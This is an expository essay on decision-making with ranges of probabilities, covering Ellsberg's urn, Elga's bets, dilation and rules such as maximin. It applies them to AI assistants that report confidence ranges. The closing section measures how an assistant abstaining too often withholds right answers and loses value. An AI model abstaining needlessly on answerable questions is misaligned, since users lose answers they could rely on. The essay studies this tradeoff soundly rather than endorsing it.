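Since the vacuous report is also valid, the evaluator has to reward informative reports too. A prize could go to the forecaster with the lowest average possibilities among those who pass the validity check, but this rewards the tightest report that fits the record, which may be narrower than an honest forecaster could have defended. If 30 percent of days turn out to be dry, the winner will be someone who gave a dry day a possibility of 0.3, even if nobody had evidence for that number beforehand.

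Luck also matters when the record is short. If the chance of a dry day is exactly 40 percent, an honest forecaster would fail about 46 percent of the time, because more than 40 of 100 days would be dry. Allowing up to 48 dry days lowers this to about 4 percent, but a forecaster who gives a dry day a possibility of 0.4 when its real chance is 45 percent would then pass about three times in four.

A forecaster can also exploit a check that pools all the reports. Suppose that every day has a 30 percent chance of being dry. The forecaster could give a vacuous report on half of the days and give a dry day a possibility of 0.15 on the other half. Dry days that were given a possibility of 0.15 would make up 15 percent of all days, so the pooled record would be valid. But on half of the days, the forecaster would be telling users that rain was at least 85 percent likely when its chance was 70 percent.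 Checking each kind of report separately would expose this, but it requires a longer record.

Conformal prediction avoids much of this problem because a program, rather than the forecaster, calculates the possibilities from past results. If a model exaggerated its confidence without changing the order of its scores across questions and answers, the possibilities would stay the same.

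## Making decisions from a range of probabilities

A single probability and a list of payoffs determine which action has the highest expected payoff. A range may leave several actions as candidates, and the user then needs a further rule to choose between them. Researchers have proposed many such rules, and the main ones lead to different choices even in the treaty question, where the answers *a*, *b* and *c* have possibilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.1.

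### Acting on an answer or abstaining

Suppose that a user who acts on *a* gains 1 if *a* is right, loses 1.7 if the answer is *b*, and breaks even if it is *c*. Abstaining always yields 0. Someone who trusts the precise probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.09 from acting, so they act. But these probabilities are only one of the credal set's four corners, and the expected gain can differ at the other three.

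| Probabilities of *a*, *b*, *c* | Expected payoff of acting |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.09 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | −0.08 |

Every other distribution in the set is a weighted average of these four, so its expected payoff is between −0.08 and 1. The weights on the nested sets give the same limits, as they did for average costs. Weighting the worst payoff in each set gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1.7) + 0.1 × (−1.7) = −0.08, and weighting the best gives 1.

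Four rules turn these numbers into advice:

- **Maximin** chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff. Here it abstains, because 0 is better than −0.08.
- **The Hurwicz rule** takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. If α is the weight on the worst case, acting is worth −0.08α + (1 − α), which is positive unless α is above about 0.93.
- **Maximality** rejects an action only if some other action has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. It permits both acting and abstaining.
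- **E-admissibility** permits any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. It also permits both.

Maximin and the precise probabilities disagree only when the loss on *b* is between 1.5 and 2. Below that range both favor acting, and above it both favor abstaining. Maximin is also extreme here, since a user who follows it gives up a possible expected gain of 1 to avoid a possible expected loss of 0.08. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) mentions that α can be interpreted as the user's own probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly. Under that interpretation, only a user who was more than 93 percent sure of the bad case would abstain.

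Another rule, which Philippe Smets advocated, splits the weight on each nested set equally among its members. This gives probabilities of 0.78 for *a*, 0.18 for *b* and 0.03 for *c*, so the expected payoff of acting is 0.47. The user then has a single probability distribution and can't be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose money. But if the possibilities came from converting the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the correct expected payoff was 0.09, so the equal split makes acting look much better than it is.

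### Choosing among several actions

With only two actions, maximality and E-admissibility always give the same result. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives an example in which they differ, with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 percent.

| Bet | Payoff for heads | Payoff for tails | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
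|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Maximin selects bet 5, considering only the best case selects bet 2, and the Hurwicz rule with equal weights selects bet 3. Interval dominance, the rule used in the adapter experiments, removes only bet 4, whose best case is below the guaranteed payoff of 2.35. Maximality also removes bet 6, because bet 1 has a higher expected payoff than bet 6 at every probability in the range.

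E-admissibility removes bet 5 as well. Bet 2 is better than bet 5 if the chance of heads is below about 41 percent, and bet 3 is better if it is above 35 percent, so bet 5 is never the best choice. Maximality keeps it because neither bet beats it throughout the range. Troffaes shows that this is questionable, because a person who takes bet 2 with probability 20 percent and bet 3 with probability 80 percent expects 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails, more than bet 5 pays.

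Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reduce to maximizing expected payoff when the credal set contains a single distribution. The rules differ in how they handle ignorance. Under maximality and E-admissibility, evidence that shrinks the credal set can rule out actions but can't add any. Maximin usually selects one action even when the report is vacuous, so its user can't tell whether the choice reflects the evidence or the rule's caution. Denœux applies five classical decision rules to four investments when nothing is known about the economy, and each investment comes first under at least one rule.

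A developer who needs an automatic decision therefore has to choose an attitude to ambiguity, because the data do not determine one. If a person will make the final choice, E-admissibility is the better filter, because it keeps every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set and lets the person choose among them.

### Ellsberg's urn

The argument for treating known and unknown chances differently rests largely on an example with an urn like the one used earlier to illustrate credal sets, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones in unknown proportion. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) asked people to choose between two bets on a single draw, and then between two others. Each winning bet pays 100 dollars.

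| Choice | Bet | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| First | red | $33 |
| First | black | $0 to $67 |
| Second | red or yellow | $33 to $100 |
| Second | black or yellow | $67 |

Most people chose red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. No single probability distribution fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable, and "red or yellow" must then be more probable than "black or yellow", since yellow adds the same amount to both. The statistician Leonard Savage had made it a principle of rational choice that an outcome that pays the same under both options should not affect the decision between them. Savage himself violated this principle when Ellsberg presented him with the bets.

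Maximin predicts the common pattern, because red has the better worst case in the first pair and "black or yellow" has the better worst case in the second. The Hurwicz rule also predicts this pattern if the weight on the worst case is above one half. If the weight is below one half, the rule predicts the opposite pattern, which a minority chose and which Ellsberg considered just as reasonable.

Ellsberg's own rule takes a weighted average of the expected payoff under the person's best estimate and the expected payoff in the worst case. The more the person trusts the estimate, the more weight it gets. In the treaty example, the two payoffs are 0.09 and −0.08, so a user should act if the best estimate deserves more than 47 percent of the weight. Asking users how much they trust the estimate seems more sensible than asking how pessimistic they are, because it concerns the quality of the evidence.

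The urn shows that thoughtful people treat the two kinds of chance differently, but not that they are right to. Someone who may pick either black or yellow can toss a fair coin to decide between them, and will then win with probability exactly 1/3, the same as for red, whatever the proportion of black to yellow. But this works only if someone offers equally good bets on both colours, and a user deciding whether to rely on a treaty date has no such offer.

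### Elga's two bets

The best-known objection to ranges is that they permit people to turn down free money. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and two bets offered one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 dollars otherwise.
- Bet B wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 dollars otherwise.

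The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H in between. Taking both bets earns 5 dollars for certain. Elga's premise is that a rational agent will not refuse both. He does not say that the agent must take both, since someone nearly certain of H would do better with B alone.

Bet A wins 15 dollars if H is false and loses 10 dollars if H is true. Bet B wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 dollars if H is false. An agent with a single probability for H never refuses both bets, because bet A is favourable if that probability is below 60 percent and bet B is favourable if it is above 40 percent. Suppose instead that the agent's probability for H ranges from 10 to 80 percent. The expected payoff then ranges from −5 to 12.50 dollars for bet A and from −7.50 to 10 dollars for bet B. Maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent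 to refuse each bet, and maximin, applied to each bet separately, requires the agent to refuse both.

Elga rejects several ways of repairing this. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45 percent, and would then take both bets. But the agent would also have to value at exactly 45 dollars a ticket that pays 100 dollars if H is true, and anyone willing to accept such precise prices has little reason to object to precise probabilities. Another proposal is that refusing bet A narrows the agent's range to 60 to 80 percent, which would make bet B attractive. But then putting on a rain poncho would make someone more confident of rain, even though their choice of clothing is no evidence about the weather.

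One remaining repair would require an agent who refuses bet A to plan to accept bet B. Another would count refusing both bets as an irrational sequence, even though each refusal is acceptable on its own. Elga replies that bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered bet A first. An agent who cares only about those consequences has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

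Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, answers that at least one imprecise theory satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. The philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made a similar point, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Elga has acknowledged it. Maximin shows how a theory can do this if the agent looks ahead and considers total winnings:

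1. If the agent has refused bet A, accepting bet B risks an expected loss of 7.50 dollars, so the agent will refuse it and end with nothing.
2. If the agent has accepted bet A, refusing bet B leaves a possible expected loss of 5 dollars, while accepting it guarantees a gain of 5 dollars. The agent will accept it.
3. The choice about bet A is therefore between 0 and a certain 5 dollars, so the agent accepts both bets.

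Under some rules, such as E-admissibility, an agent who looks ahead and has refused bet A may still refuse bet B. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that imprecise agents can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They accept rules that permit but do not require the agent to refuse both bets. They add that Elga's reasoning would equally show that any two goods can be ranked, which seems too strong.

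Other philosophers, including Sarah Moss, Rohan Sud and Susanna Rinard, have proposed new decision theories, but the encyclopedia cites an argument that all three theories have trouble with a version of Ellsberg's choices. A rule that handles Elga's bets can conflict with the choices people commonly make in Ellsberg's case. For example, an agent who always acts on the same probability from the range will never refuse both of Elga's bets, but will also never show Ellsberg's common pattern.

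Elga is right that refusing both bets is a mistake for someone who knows both will be offered. But the mistake comes from judging each bet on its own, so the example does not show that the agent should have had a single probability for rain. As Elga says, a person may have no motive to follow yesterday's plan, but a developer can choose a program's whole policy in advance. Of the four possible policies for these bets, taking neither is worse than taking both whether or not it rains, so every rule above would discard it.

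### Dilation

New evidence normally narrows a range of probabilities, but sometimes it widens the range, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White devised a thought experiment to make this look absurd. Suppose you know nothing about whether a treaty took effect before 1950. A friend who knows writes the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, then paints over the coin's markings so that you can see only the words. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "before 1950" facing up. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

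Let *x* be the probability that the treaty took effect before 1950. The words "before 1950" face up in two cases:

- The treaty is that old and the coin landed heads, which has probability *x*/2.
- The treaty is more recent and the coin landed tails, which has probability (1 − *x*)/2.

The two probabilities add up to 1/2, so the probability of heads given what you see is (*x*/2)/(1/2) = *x*. You know nothing about the treaty, so *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, and the probability of heads widens from exactly 50 percent to anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. If "1950 or later" faces up instead, the probability of heads is 1 − *x*, which has the same range. You knew before looking that the coin was fair and that seeing either side would leave you with no opinion about how it landed.

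White argues that this violates the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which people's present beliefs should match what they expect to believe later. If every possible observation will lead to a range of 0 to 100 percent, the principle seems to require that range now.

In his reply, James Joyce treats a credal set as a committee. A member who thinks the treaty is probably old, with *x* = 0.9, gives heads 90 percent after seeing "before 1950" and 10 percent after seeing "1950 or later". The two observations are equally likely, so the member's expected future probability is 50 percent, as the principle requires. The same is true of every other member. The committee's range of probabilities is the same after either observation, but the member most confident of heads after one is least confident after the other, and comparing only the ranges doesn't show this.

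Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account, combined with that principle, can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so the account's defenders must either give a strong reason to reject the principle or accept precise probabilities in White's case. Joyce's reply still explains why the range widens. Looking at the coin is irrelevant to heads only if *x* is exactly one half, and someone who knows nothing about the treaty has no grounds for that number. A person who was 90 percent sure that the treaty was old would become 90 percent sure of heads, which is also surprising at first but plainly correct.

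The practical problem is harder to dismiss. Suppose a bet on the coin wins 11 dollars for heads and loses 10 dollars for tails. Before looking, the agent expects to gain 50 cents and accepts. After looking, the expected payoff could be anything from −10 to 11 dollars, so a maximin agent refuses. Such an agent would pay up to 50 cents not to see the coin. An agent with a single probability never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides. As with Elga's bets, the maximin agent can avoid the loss by adopting a policy in advance, in this case accepting the bet whatever the coin shows.

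The same arithmetic applies when an assistant consults a source of unknown reliability. Suppose the assistant gives each answer to a yes/no question 50 percent, and then finds a web page that says "yes". If such pages are right with probability *r*, the probability of "yes" becomes *r*. When *r* could be anything from 0 to 1, reading the page dilates the assistant's range to 0 to 100 percent, which is vacuous. If the developer can assume that the page is no worse than a coin toss, the range becomes 50 to 100 percent, and if such pages are right 70 to 90 percent of the time, it becomes 70 to 90 percent. The range therefore dilates more when less is known about the page's reliability, which is another reason not to start from a set of all possible opinions. A wide range also does not always indicate scarce evidence, since the assistant's range was narrowest before it had read anything.

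### How people respond to ranges

Ellsberg found that when probabilities are ambiguous, many people "act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely" than their best estimates would indicate, rather than ignoring the ambiguity or expecting the worst. If an AI system gave its answer a 60 to 80 percent chance of being correct, someone who responded this way might treat the range as 65 percent, and would then rely on the answer less often than someone who had been told 70 percent.

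This is indirect evidence about AI systems. Ellsberg's bets were hypothetical, the people who considered them were mostly economists and decision theorists at seminars, and they could see why the proportion of black balls was unknown. A user of an assistant has no such explanation for a wide range, and may mistake it for a confidence interval. To test how users respond to ranges, an experimenter could show two groups the same answers, labeled "70 percent" for one group and "60 to 80 percent" for the other, and record how often each group relies on the right answers and on the wrong ones. Asking people how much they trust the system would not be enough, because lower trust is an improvement when the answer is wrong.

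A developer should also avoid applying caution twice. If a program withholds every answer whose lower probability is too low and then prints a range next to each remaining answer, a reader who responds like Ellsberg's subjects will discount answers that the program has already screened.

### The cost of abstaining

An assistant that abstains avoids errors but also withholds right answers. The table gives a rough estimate of each policy's score on 100 questions, based on the results that Manchingal and colleagues obtained with Llama on questions about passages. A right answer is worth 1 point and an abstention 0. The first row assumes 76 percent accuracy, the middle of the range for the three models when they always answered.

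| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | If it costs 4 | If it costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 76 | 24 | 52 | −20 | −284 |
| Lower probability at least 0.5 | 38 | 2 | 36 | 30 | 8 |
| Lower probability at least 0.8 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

If errors are no worse than right answers are good, abstaining by either rule wastes much of the system's value.

In the middle column of scores, where an error loses 4 points, maximin gives the same cut-off of 0.8 as the earlier comparison of harm and benefit, but the looser cut-off scores nearly twice as much. It adds 24 answers with lower probabilities between 0.5 and 0.8, and 22 of them are right. The lower probabilities were much lower than the share of answers the model got right, so a rule that relied on them abstained too often. The stricter cut-off scores higher only if an error loses more than about 11 points,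 and that figure is uncertain because it depends on a handful of errors. Developers should therefore choose the cut-off by comparing total scores when they have a record of past answers, and use maximin when they have no record and a mistake would be hard to undo.
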